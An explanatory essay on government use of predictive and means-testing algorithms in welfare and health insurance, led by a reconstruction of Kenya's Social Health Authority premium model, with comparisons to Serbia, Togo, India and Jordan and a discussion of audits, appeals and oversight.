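In 2023 only about a quarter of Kenyans had health cover, and most of those had formal jobs, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026). In October 2024 the government replaced the National Health Insurance Fund with the Social Health Authority and made registration compulsory. Employers deduct 2.75 per cent of an employee's pay. The authority wants the same share from everyone else, but 83 per cent of workers are in the informal economy and have no payslips, according to Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026).

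The authority uses a proxy means test for these households. It enters 43 variables, such as roof material, water source, schooling and radio ownership, into a linear regression and charges households 2.75 per cent of their predicted income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. Statisticians fitted the weights to a 2021 survey of 17,000 households, with separate equations for towns and the countryside. The equations actually predict the logarithm of consumption per person, which survey teams can measure more reliably than income.

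Africa Uncensored illustrates the calculation with an invented farming couple in Murang'a County who have two children and live on 11,000 shillings a month. Owning their home adds 3,287 shillings to their estimated income, a phone adds 2,970 and a radio 1,234, while the iron roof takes off 1,710. The final estimate is 18,500 shillings, so at 2.75 per cent they would owe about 509 shillings a month instead of 303. The form has no question that would reveal their bad harvest.

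### Why regression overestimates the poorest

As with any proxy means test, the estimates bunch towards the middle, because the form records some signs of poverty but misses others, such as illness or a failed crop.

How strongly they bunch depends on the fit of the model, R², which is the share of the variation in consumption that the variables explain, from 0 to 1. For a linear regression, the average prediction follows a simple rule, with both distances on the logarithmic scale:

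predicted distance from the mean ≈ R² × actual distance from the mean

If the logarithm of consumption has a standard deviation of 0.6, a plausible illustrative figure, a household two standard deviations below the mean consumes about 30 per cent as much as a typical one.

| | R² | Actual consumption | Average prediction | Premium compared with the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor rural household | 0.46 | 30% of typical | 58% of typical | 1.9 times |
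| Very poor urban household | 0.66 | 30% of typical | 45% of typical | 1.5 times |
| Very rich rural household | 0.46 | 332% of typical | 174% of typical | 0.5 times |

Better variables would shrink these errors, but only a perfect fit would remove them. Designers can also shift the errors. If they lower every estimate, fewer poor households pay too much and more rich ones pay too little. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told Africa Uncensored that the government chose to assess the better-off correctly and accept more overcharging of the poor. He reasoned that a rich household would never report paying too little, but a poor one could appeal.

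This is a reasonable point about who complains, but it made the scheme's accuracy depend on appeals by the households least able to make them.

### What the reconstruction found

Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes how the newsroom rebuilt the model with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian, using the same survey, variables and type of equation. The reporters fitted the weights to 80 per cent of the households and tested them on the other 20 per cent. The fit was 0.66 in towns and 0.46 in the countryside.

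The reconstruction overestimated the consumption of 80 per cent of the poorest households and got 16 per cent right. It underestimated the consumption of more than 60 per cent of the wealthiest. It placed 39 per cent of the poorest two-fifths of households above that group, and more than half of the poorest quarter too high. It was more likely to miss poor households that had electricity, a head who had finished secondary school, or mostly female members. The survey included an elderly farmer and his wife who sometimes skipped meals. Under the model, their premium would have been more than two and a half times the correct amount, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio.

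The 80 per cent figure is less surprising than it sounds, because any regression with a moderate fit will overestimate most of the poorest households. A household overcharged by 20 shillings also counts the same in this figure as one overcharged by 500, although the size of the overcharge matters more for judging the harm.

The reporters also never had the authority's weights, and the authority may have cleaned the data differently or adjusted the estimates afterwards. But their model's fit resembles that in a working paper on the same survey, which at least one of the system's early developers co-wrote. Academics at three universities also reviewed the reconstruction. Survey teams collected the test data, whereas households registering for insurance report their own circumstances and may understate what they own. The reporters did not test any alternative to a proxy means test, so their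 results can't show that another method would do better.

### What each check achieved

Kenya's government received several warnings before launch. According to one of Africa Uncensored's unnamed sources, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization cautioned that the model would handle irregular earnings poorly. IDinsight, a consultancy the authority hired to evaluate the model, called it "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It found that the survey included too few very poor households and predated several economic shocks.

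IDinsight delivered its final assessment at the end of September 2024, days before launch. It proposed changes that it expected to improve predictions for low-income households by 7 per cent, but it would not guarantee that they would improve the model as a whole. It also recommended giving people a way to contest their premiums. The government went ahead with the launch as scheduled.

The proposed changes may not have helped. When Lighthouse Reports tested them, the share of households in the correct income band fell from 54 to 47 per cent. But the test used the 2021 survey, which IDinsight had criticised as out of date, so the result doesn't show how the changes would have worked in 2024. In any case, the authority said a year later that it was using the original type of equation.

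The public approval process was equally weak. The government published the formula in the official gazette in March 2024 without listing its variables. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told Africa Uncensored that it "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian". In July the High Court struck down the law behind the scheme, partly because Parliament had not consulted the public properly. The Court of Appeal suspended that ruling in September, which let the launch go ahead.

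In August 2025, after launch, the reporters used Kenya's access-to-information law to ask the authority for its variables and weights, but got no answer. They went to the Ombudsman, a small office that handles complaints about public bodies, and it ordered the authority to respond. In November the authority sent ten pages that listed the variables but not the weights. Without the Ombudsman's power to demand an answer, there would probably have been no reconstruction.

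For households, the remaining check was an automated appeal line. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi, was pregnant and struggling to pay her premium when she asked for a reduction. Lighthouse Reports found that the line denied her appeal without giving a reason. One case doesn't show how the line treats other people, but Khaoya's defence of the design depended on appeals working for almost everyone the model overcharged.

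Kenya evidently had enough expertise for Green's first stage, since consultants evaluated the model and identified its main fault in time. But no rule required the government to wait for their report and respond to it. One source told Africa Uncensored that pressure to launch came from "a very high place", and more statistical training in the ministry would not have removed that pressure.

The second stage needed a summary that a legislator could use, because few people can judge a regression formula. Anyone can understand that four in five of the poorest households would pay too much. One analyst could probably have produced that figure within a few weeks, since the government already had the survey, the variables and the equation.

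### The authority's reply, and what has changed

The authority responded to the investigation in May 2026 by arguing that the old fund had been far less fair, Nairobi Leo reports. Under that fund, an informal worker earning 10,000 shillings a month paid a flat 500, or 5 per cent, while someone earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17 per cent.

This is a good argument, because at 2.75 per cent a premium exceeds the 500 shillings the old fund charged only when the estimated income is above about 18,200. The invented farming couple, whom the model overcharges by two-thirds, would pay almost exactly that amount. But informal workers could choose whether to join the old fund, and the new premium is compulsory.

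The authority also said that it groups households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each band, to protect people whose income the model overestimates. The reconstruction left out this step, so the real overcharges could be smaller than estimated. The authority's other evidence is weaker. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports the authority's statement that 92 per cent of informal households were assessed at 850 shillings a month or less. But that 92 per cent would include a family living on 11,000 shillings a month and charged 850, nearly 8 per cent of its income. To answer the criticism, the authority would have to compare premiums with measured incomes.

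It promised clearer decisions, help with appeals for people who are offline, shorter reviews and corrections of genuine errors. It was still using the means test in November 2026, according to Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026).

In July, President William Ruto dropped a means-tested model for funding university students, and a senator urged him to reconsider the health scheme too, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). Ruto's stated reason was that the model had nearly closed most universities, not that it had misjudged families.

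Financial pressure may force a change in health insurance as well. Capital FM's *Only 1 in 6 SHA members actively contributing despite 32m registration* (2026) reports that parliament's health committee pressed the authority in August to get more members to contribute, and that the authority was working on flexible payments for people with irregular incomes. The one-in-six figure exaggerates the problem because registered members include dependants. But Africa Check's figures for March suggest that the rate is even lower among informal workers. The scheme had 4.78 million active contributors and 4.2 million principal members with formal jobs. If all those with formal jobs were paying through their employers, only about 580,000 of the 12.6 million informal members were contributing, or fewer than one in twenty.

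Wrong premiums can't explain all of this, since many informal workers would struggle to pay even a correct one every month. Still, the overcharging may have made the scheme less fair and reduced the number of people paying into it.

### Four hundred files

An auditor with access to real cases could settle much of the argument over Kenya's model by examining only a small number of them. The same method works for refusals of food or cash.

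Suppose that software refuses 100,000 people a year. An auditor picks 400 of them at random and re-investigates each one with evidence from outside the system, including phone calls and home visits. She finds that 32 refusals, or 8 per cent, were wrong. The 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

The true error rate is probably between 5.3 and 10.7 per cent, which means the software wrongly refused between 5,300 and 10,700 people. If each investigation takes two hours, the audit takes a small fraction of the time a full review would.

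| | Cases | Hours | Officials working for a year | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 400 | 800 | about half of one | 32 |
| Review of every refusal | 100,000 | 200,000 | about 114 | up to 8,000 |

The precision of a random audit depends on the number of files sampled and hardly at all on the total number of refusals, so a sample of 400 would work equally well in a country with ten million refusals. This makes random audits especially suitable for governments with few staff.

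But the audit leaves about 7,970 people wrongly refused, and it helps them only if somebody has to act on the result. The agency could agree beforehand to stop automatic refusals and search its past cases if the lower end of the estimate exceeds 5 per cent. The lower end here is 5.3 per cent, so the agency would have to do both. Without such a commitment, a minister can decide that the estimated 8 per cent is acceptable.

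The sample also has to be random, so the agency can't choose the files. A bigger problem is tracing people who have moved or have no phone. If the auditor can't trace 80 of the 400 and finds that 8 per cent of the others were wrongly refused, the error rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 6 to 26 per cent. She would do better to spend money on finding those 80 than on adding 400 more names. Small groups also need extra cases. If only 40 people in the sample speak a minority language, the margin of error for them is more than 8 percentage points.

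In Kenya, an auditor could visit 400 randomly chosen households, measure their consumption with the national survey's own questions and compare the correct premium with the one they were charged. This would test the real weights, the answers people gave and the authority's use of bands, none of which were available to the reporters. At an assumed 10,000 shillings a household, the audit would cost 4 million shillings. The digital system behind the health reforms cost more than 100 billion shillings, according to Lighthouse Reports.

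### Rules without the institutions to apply them

Auditors can't audit a system they don't know exists. Adams and colleagues found that 58 per cent of the 135 countries in their 2026 index had some framework on AI transparency, but only 18 per cent required governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems. Disclosure was the weakest of the 17 policy areas they assessed. Twenty-six per cent of countries had a framework for fair and accountable public procurement of AI.

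Governments have also favoured easier forms of implementation. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops under their frameworks, while 22 had set up systems for monitoring and evaluation. In the Global South, 78 per cent of the policy areas covered by a framework had only non-binding rules, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North. These figures come from public documents and may omit some work inside ministries, but people who need to challenge a decision can't use unpublished safeguards.

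Adams and colleagues name redress as one of ten priorities, and some poorer countries have already legislated for it. The Kyrgyz Republic's 2025 Digital Code lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people ask for human intervention and contest decisions made by software alone. These rights are better than principles, but they still work only if the person knows about the decision and an institution is able to investigate it.

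Disclosure costs less than approval or audit. A 2025 directive in Colombia requires public bodies to publish each system's purpose, developer and data. A ministry could add the error rate for each income group and the date of the last audit. Nobody can use error rates to cheat, so the usual objection to disclosure, that people will cheat if they know how the system works, doesn't apply to them. That objection may justify keeping the exact weights from the public, though not from an auditor. Some Kenyans, for example, might well hide a radio if they knew it added 1,234 shillings to their estimated income.

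### Who could require an audit

Data protection authorities already have some of the necessary powers. Kenya's data commissioner can audit organisations that handle personal data, and the law requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing. In 2021 the High Court halted the rollout of a national identity card because the government had skipped that assessment. But these authorities mainly regulate how agencies collect and use data, so they may miss a premium formula that overcharges a family whose data are accurate and lawfully obtained.

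State auditors are probably the best place to start. They are usually independent of the ministries they examine, have a legal right to see records and already report to parliament. In 2025 Kenya's Auditor-General found that the government did not own the digital system its health scheme runs on. But because auditors tend to look for money paid to the wrong people, they would also need to sample refusals and hire investigators who can visit homes.

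Courts can compel an agency to open a system to examination. In 2022 a court in Buenos Aires ordered a technical examination of the city's face recognition system, which by law could search only for fugitives. The examination found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court ruled the system unconstitutional. But a court acts only when somebody sues, often years after the harm began, and the state can appeal, as it did after the South African grant judgment.

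Legislatures can withhold money until an agency publishes an audit, which is a stronger power than any of these. They are least likely to use this power on a president's flagship programme when his supporters hold the majority. They may also care more about revenue than error rates, as the Kenyan committee's demands suggest.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years. It found no full published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, although its definition excludes journalism and therefore the Kenyan reconstruction. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think that development banks, aid agencies and foundations could be the first to act.

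They also describe two of their own audits, which the organisations involved never released. One, delivered in March 2020, examined a model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for their risk of harm. Its developers advertised a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk. But at the threshold that triggered alerts, the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the training data included nobody of that age. Because the audit was not released, those children's families could not use its findings in an appeal.

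Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year that goes specifically to AI in development, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They want funders to require evaluation, pay for it within the project budget, and measure effects on people instead of scores on technical tests. They also want funders to include AI in their existing checks, secure publication by contract before anyone knows the findings, and invest in tools that other auditors can reuse. Medicine has a precedent for setting such conditions. After journal editors made registration of clinical trials a condition of publication in 2005, registrations in the main American database tripled within two years.

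Both work for an organisation that carries out audits, so they would benefit from the demand for audits they call for. They argue that the shortage of audits is at root a problem of funding, not capacity, yet they call weak institutions the hardest constraint they meet in practice. Both claims can be true, because a funder can hire a competent auditor within months but can't make a ministry correct what the auditor finds.

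Funders also have little influence over systems that governments pay for themselves. And a foreign lender that decides which systems are good enough takes over a decision that Green wanted to give to the public. Dividing the work would reduce that problem. The funder could pay for the audit, the state auditor could choose the investigators and draw the sample, and the loan agreement could require publication on a fixed date, before parliament votes on the next year's budget.

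## Whether a government that cannot oversee a system should use it

An audit might find that software wrongly refuses 8,000 people a year in a country whose reviewers can correct 500 cases. The ministry can hire more reviewers if it has the money, accept the errors, or stop using the software. Several human rights bodies think it should stop using the software.

### The argument for restraint

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

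1. A government may decide who gets food, income or health care only if people have a working way to get wrong decisions corrected.
2. For some automated systems, some governments cannot provide one.
3. Those governments should therefore not use those systems.

Amnesty International's *Social Protection in the Digital Age* (2024) comes closest to making the full case against using a system that a government cannot oversee. It says that remedies must be accessible, affordable and timely, and that a system "must never be deployed" if it could harm human rights and nobody can effectively prevent the harm. If the harm appears after launch, it says, the government should withdraw the system. UN News (2024) reports that in March 2024 the UN General Assembly called on states "to refrain from or cease" using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. *The ghost in the bureaucracy*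 (Moloto, 2026) cites South African research for the claim that automating services without capable institutions "simply automates inequality".

Human Rights Watch goes further in *Jordan* (2023), calling on Jordan and the World Bank to phase out cash programmes that select people purely by income and socio-economic status, and to move towards universal support. Better reviewers would not resolve its objection to selecting people this way. Amnesty's test, read literally, would rule out even paper forms, because any way of deciding who gets food can harm somebody and no government can prevent every error. The test needs a standard for how much uncorrected error is too much.

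Serbia illustrates Amnesty's concern. In March 2022 the government introduced the Social Card registry, which combines data from official databases and flags welfare cases for social workers to review. A year later, social workers told a father of four named Bogdan that he had too much money in the bank, about 770 euros. He said he had no bank account. They could not tell him which account it was and said it was up to him to prove the mistake, and meanwhile his family could not buy food.

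In Serbia, many people told Amnesty that their social workers had said "it's the new system from Belgrade that decided". Some social workers said that the software did not let them override a notification, and others feared punishment if they did. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) reports that 22,000 to 27,000 people lost support, often because of bad data, such as a car long since sold for scrap or a funeral donation counted as income. It adds that the registry limited social workers' freedom to check cases through home visits. Serbia already employed people who could have corrected the errors, so the main problem was their lack of authority rather than a shortage of staff.

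### Compared with the officials it replaced

Defenders of automation say that the manual process also makes mistakes, takes months and invites bribes. Jayesh Ranjan, the Telangana official who defended the state's matching software, told Pulitzer Center reporters that the old in-person checks were opaque and depended on officials' discretion, which they misused. The activist S.Q. Masood replied that people could at least go to a local official and get an answer, whereas "now the officials just don't know". Without an error rate for the old home visits, nobody can say which process wrongly refused more families.

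The objection is sound in principle. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 150 of 1,000 eligible households and later correct a third of those errors, leaving 100 households without food. Software wrongly refuses 80, and appeals correct only 5 per cent of those errors, leaving 76. A government that always insisted on a working appeals process would choose the officials, and 24 more households would go without food.

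But a one-year count makes the software look better than it would over several years, because software tends to repeat its errors. If a refused household applies again next year, it may meet a different official, or the same official may decide differently. The software will probably compare the same records and make the same false match. The table ignores appeals and assumes that refused households reapply every year, that accepted households stay accepted, and that officials' errors are independent from one year to the next.

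| Eligible households without the benefit | Officials | Software |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 150 | 80 |
| Second year | 23 | 80 |
| Third year | 3 | 80 |
| Total household-years lost | 176 | 240 |

The software makes about half as many errors as officials in the first year but does more harm over three years. Real officials do more harm than the table shows, because an official who dislikes a family's caste may refuse that family every time. The comparison depends on both how many mistakes each process makes and how often it repeats them.

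Software also removes only some opportunities for corruption. Telangana refused Maher Bee a food card because of a car she did not own. She says she buys the same subsidised rice from dealers who siphon it off, and pays 10 rupees a kilogram instead of three. This theft happens after officials have decided who is eligible, so a stricter eligibility check does not stop it.

*India's digital welfare system is quietly eroding people's basic rights* (IDR) argues that governments present digitisation as a cure for official discretion and end up prioritising traceability over the ability to correct mistakes. Officials can use discretion to demand bribes, but they can also use it to help a widow whose record is wrong. A ministry could let officials keep correcting such mistakes, and limit bribery, by recording every override and checking a random sample.

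### Togo, where there was no register to use

Togo's emergency cash programme, Novissi, is the best case for using a model that few people could challenge. In 2020 the government wanted to pay poor people in rural areas during the pandemic but had no national register of household poverty. It chose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons (small districts) and then had to select people within them.

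*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model did this. Researchers surveyed a sample of people about their living standards, then trained the model to recognise patterns of phone use associated with poverty. It could then estimate the consumption of anyone with a phone record. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) explains that applicants answered a short text survey on their phones and gave a voter number. Those who qualified received monthly mobile money payments for five months, starting immediately. The programme paid hundreds of thousands of people between November 2020 and August 2021.

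The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) compares the model with paying everyone in the poorest areas. It measures both by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen poor person as poorer than a randomly chosen better-off one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method in rural Togo | AUC |
|---|---|
| Phone model | 0.70 |
| Choosing by prefecture (larger district) | 0.64 |
| Choosing by canton | 0.59 |

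The phone model made 4 to 21 per cent fewer exclusion errors than the geographic methods. Those methods were no easier to challenge, because a destitute family in a canton that was not selected could not show that anyone had made a mistake. Refusing to use the model would therefore have led to more exclusion errors without improving appeals.

But Togo's situation was unusually favourable to the model. The money was new and temporary, so a family wrongly refused stayed as poor as before but did not lose food it was counting on. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024) notes that people without access to a phone could not be paid, however poor they were. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) shows that the model's accuracy varied between regions. Aiken and colleagues also estimated that the model made 9 to 35 per cent more exclusion errors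 than methods that need a full register of households would have. A government that has such a register, or time to build one, has less reason to use phone data.

Later results are mixed. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) tested a similar model in Afghanistan by comparing its results with the choices of an aid programme that had selected families through village rankings and a short survey. *Poverty Mapping* gives scores of 0.68 for phone data, 0.73 for household assets and 0.78 for the two combined. In Bangladesh, phone data found far fewer of the poorest households than a proxy means test did, although Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues concluded that its low cost could still make it better value for a national programme.

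Frota would let predictions inform decisions about entitlements but never settle them. Togo broke that rule with Novissi. Following it would have required officials to judge hundreds of thousands of applications during a pandemic, and the payments would have come later or not at all. Frota could answer that emergency cash differs from a benefit people have a legal right to. That distinction seems reasonable, provided the emergency has an end date.

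### Building or borrowing reviewers

A ministry that says it cannot review a system's decisions sometimes could do so if it were required to. Telangana's officials processed more than 200,000 applications in about three months after the Supreme Court ordered a re-check. The state also spent about $36,000 running a call centre that checked on payments to farmers. According to allAfrica, Kenya's government says it has recruited more than 107,000 community health promoters. If each spent one hour a month on disputed health premiums, together they would do the work of about 670 full-time officials, but their findings would have to be given some authority over the premium.

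These examples involve temporary efforts or staff who have other jobs. Court orders and one-off campaigns show that a state can find staff quickly, but not that it can keep them. There is little direct evidence on what a permanent review office costs in a poor country or how long it takes to work well.

Foreign experts can help with only some of the work of oversight. A foreign statistician can test a premium formula within weeks, but is not much help when someone has to ask a farmer about his harvest in his own language. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) reports interviews with 21 people who develop health AI in such countries. They considered human oversight indispensable, but said that a shortage of local training in AI ethics and governance leads to weak oversight and overreliance on foreign experts. All came from projects with the same Canadian funder,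 so their views may not represent those of commercial suppliers.

Lenders could pay for local reviewers as well as for software. According to Amnesty, the World Bank funded Serbia's registry as a precondition of a loan of 82.6 million euros. One per cent of that sum would have paid 55 reviewers for a year, assuming a salary of 15,000 euros each. They could have spent nearly four hours on each of 25,000 lost cases, though they would also have needed the power to overrule the registry.

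The order matters too. If hiring and training take six months and the software wrongly refuses 1,000 people a month, a ministry that launches first will have 6,000 wrongful refusals waiting when its reviewers start. It could instead limit the launch to what its present staff can handle:

decisions a month = review hours ÷ (share needing review × hours per review)

Three reviewers who each have 120 hours a month can complete 1,080 twenty-minute reviews. If one decision in ten needs review, they can oversee 10,800 decisions a month. A ministry with this staff that makes 100,000 decisions a month should start using the system in a few districts and expand as it hires more reviewers.

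A government could also choose a system that takes less skill to check. Frota describes online calculators in Portugal that let people work out their benefits with the same legal formula the administration uses. Someone with help at a service desk could use one to spot an error, which they cannot do with a model based on phone data.

The case against using an AI system is therefore strongest when it refuses or stops basic support in more cases than its reviewers can check. A government that still wants to use one should have to show that, over several years, the realistic alternative would wrongly leave more people without support.

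### When there is no expert to ask

Some health lawyers argue that requiring a human expert to check medical AI can deny people care. Laws and guidelines often expect a doctor to confirm what the software recommends. But in a district with nobody trained to read malaria slides, the clinic wants the software because it has no expert. The lawyers would move the duty of oversight from the clinic to the state, which would certify a tool before use and regulate it afterwards. They base this on the human right to benefit from scientific progress.

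Suppose a nurse recognises 60 of 100 malaria cases alone and 85 with the software. If the law forbids the software until a specialist arrives, 25 more patients go untreated.

The opposing worry is that poor districts will get software with no recourse while cities get doctors, and that this will become permanent. A ministry with a cheap tool has less reason to train anyone. Certification does not help a patient whose slide the software misread, and it comes before the tool has been used in local conditions. One developer in the interview study described a system that scored 99 per cent for accuracy but was of little practical use.

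The government could address both sides' concerns without putting a specialist in every clinic. It could authorize nurses to ignore the tool's output and give them a doctor to phone about doubtful cases. A distant laboratory could reread a random sample of slides each month. Permission to use the tool without an expert could expire after three years unless the ministry had trained an agreed number of people by then. This deadline would be hard to enforce by closing the service, because that would hurt patients first, so the penalty should come out of the ministry's budget.

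The argument applies much less to welfare, because checking whether the widow has a salary does not require years of specialist training. Software that refuses people benefits also does not fill a gap in a service the way software for reading slides does.

### Letting software approve but never refuse

A government could let software approve clear cases and send every other case to a person. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 monthly applicants are eligible, and the software correctly approves 6,000 of them the same day. Officials then have 4,000 cases to read. At 15 minutes each, this takes 1,000 hours, instead of the 2,500 needed to read all 10,000.

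Three reviewers with 360 hours would finish 1,440 cases and leave 2,560 waiting. Nobody has refused the people still waiting, but they have received no money either. Many are eligible applicants with messy records, who are often the poorest. Reviewers may also come to suspect a case merely because the software did not approve it.

A 30-day deadline would help. If nobody has decided a case by then, the agency could pay the applicant until somebody does. A quarter of the 4,000 unapproved applicants are eligible, well above the one in ten that would justify paying them while they wait if the harms are weighed as they were for appellants.

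Jordan's Takaful programme is a harder case. According to Amnesty, its algorithm ranks applicants from poorest to least poor, and the programme enrols them in that order until places run out. Each automatic approval uses up a place, so the software in effect refuses the families left without one, even if it never issues a refusal. A rule against automated refusals would therefore achieve nothing unless the budget grew with the number of eligible people, or officials reserved some places for cases they had reviewed themselves.

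Governments can also use software to look for people who are missing out on welfare. Frota recommends using algorithms to flag wrongful exclusion, and points to research on a South Korean system that searches for people in need whom welfare services have missed. If such a system wrongly flags someone, an official makes an unnecessary visit, but nobody loses a meal. Officials still have to make the visits, and a family that fears the state may not welcome them.

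### Decisions that officials can undo

Another option is to automate only decisions that officials can reverse. The test is whether a later correction would put the person back where she was. A reminder sent to the wrong address usually passes this test, but stopping a food ration does not. Officials could formally reverse the decision about Bogdan's support, but his family went short while he looked for proof that he had no bank account.

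A court's hearing list is harder to classify. Software that orders cases does not decide guilt, and a clerk can move a case up the list in a minute. But if the software wrongly delays the hearing of a man in jail by three weeks, a later correction cannot undo the extra time he spent there. The same delay may do no harm to a tenant and landlord who both want more time. A court would have to sort cases by how a delay would affect the people involved, and keep urgent ones such as bail out of the automated list.

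A government that limits software to reversible decisions reduces the damage per error, and so needs fewer reviewers. It still needs some, because even a harmless error has to be noticed before anyone can undo it.

### Trials that can stop

A government unsure whether it can oversee a system could try the system in a few districts and commit beforehand to stopping the trial if the system does badly. For example, officials could reinvestigate 100 randomly chosen refusals each month and stop the trial if ten or more were wrong.

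| True share of refusals that are wrong | Chance that one month's check stops the trial |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 3% |
| 15% | about 94% |

This rule would stop a bad system quickly. It could also stop an acceptable one. If 5 per cent of refusals are wrong, the chance of that is about 16 per cent over six monthly checks. That risk seems worth taking when the system decides who gets food or cash, and the ministry could restart the trial after a larger audit.

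People in the trial still bear the risk. If the districts refuse 10,000 people a month and 15 per cent of those refusals are wrong, 1,500 people lose their support before the first check is complete. The ministry should therefore set aside money to find and repay all of them, including those outside the sample of 100.

Stopping a system is harder when a programme has nothing to fall back on. When Amsterdam abandoned its welfare fraud model, it still had caseworkers to select cases. If Togo had switched off the phone model halfway through Novissi, it might have had to stop payments or choose recipients by canton, with more errors. A stopping rule has to specify a replacement, and the government has to keep it ready. In Serbia, that would have meant letting social workers continue home visits during the trial, so that they still had the authority and the habit of making them when the registry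 failed.

### Giving the benefit to everyone

Universal provision removes the means test and the errors that reviewers would have to correct. Frota cites research finding that proxy means tests can miss more than 70 per cent of the people they should reach. Human Rights Watch's proposal for Jordan would end that kind of mistake.

The difficulty with paying every household equally is the cost. In the hypothetical district of 1,000 households, a means test gives 200 grants of 30 a month, and 120 of them go to the 200 poorest households. The same budget shared equally would give every household 6. If the poorest households live on 100 a month and wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, the equal payment would do them, as a group, about 37 per cent as much good as the means test. Matching the means test would take a payment of about 17 per household, at nearly three times the cost. On the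 original budget, even a means test that missed 70 per cent of the poorest households would do more for them as a group than the equal payment.

This calculation leaves out important advantages of universal payments. Everyone receives something, nobody has to pay for travel to an appeal, and households just above the poverty line benefit too. Programmes that reach most voters may also attract bigger budgets. Governments can lower the cost by paying everyone in a group that tends to be poor, such as older people, though paying by age requires reliable birth dates.

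Flat rules are riskier when the government collects money, since a flat charge like Kenya's old health premium falls hardest on the poor. Universal payments also leave identity checks in place, and a fingerprint reader can turn away someone whose eligibility nobody disputes. Amnesty International, in *Global* (2024), notes that journalists and researchers have documented people losing benefits because of India's biometric identity system.

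Kenya's retreat from means-tested university funding shows that a means test can continue after a government abolishes it. The 2023 model sorted students into bands that set their scholarship, loan and what their family had to pay. In July 2026 President William Ruto promised full funding for every student placed in a university or college. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that he admitted the state had promised 80 per cent funding and delivered 40, and that some poor students had given up places in medicine because their families could not pay their share. A more accurate test might have helped those students, but it would not have closed the gap in university budgets.

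The plan that followed was less universal than promised. Nyaundi reports in *Inside Ruto's university funding grand plan* that most students would get loans, with scholarships only for top performers and for poor and vulnerable families, so somebody still has to decide which families are poor. Mnyamwezi reports in *Wundanyi MP Mwashako opposes proposed Tertiary Education Placement and Funding Bill* that one legislator warned the change could lock out needy students.

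Ruto signed the law in December. Every student the state places is now eligible for a loan, a scholarship or both, according to allAfrica. A poor student whom the new funding authority wrongly classifies as better off will therefore probably have more debt rather than no support. This harm is smaller, and the authority could undo it by turning the loan into a scholarship. But some students will turn down a place because they fear the debt, and a later correction will not help them.

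allAfrica's *New TEFA Agency to Take Over HELB, Universities Fund and Tvet Fund* (2026) adds that employers may deduct no more than 15 per cent of a graduate's earnings for repayments, and that the authority can waive loans in cases of hardship. This moves part of the means test from a family's estimated income to the graduate's actual pay, which is much better evidence than a questionnaire. But most Kenyan workers have no payslip. When a graduate who sells vegetables asks for a waiver, an official will still have to find out what she earns.
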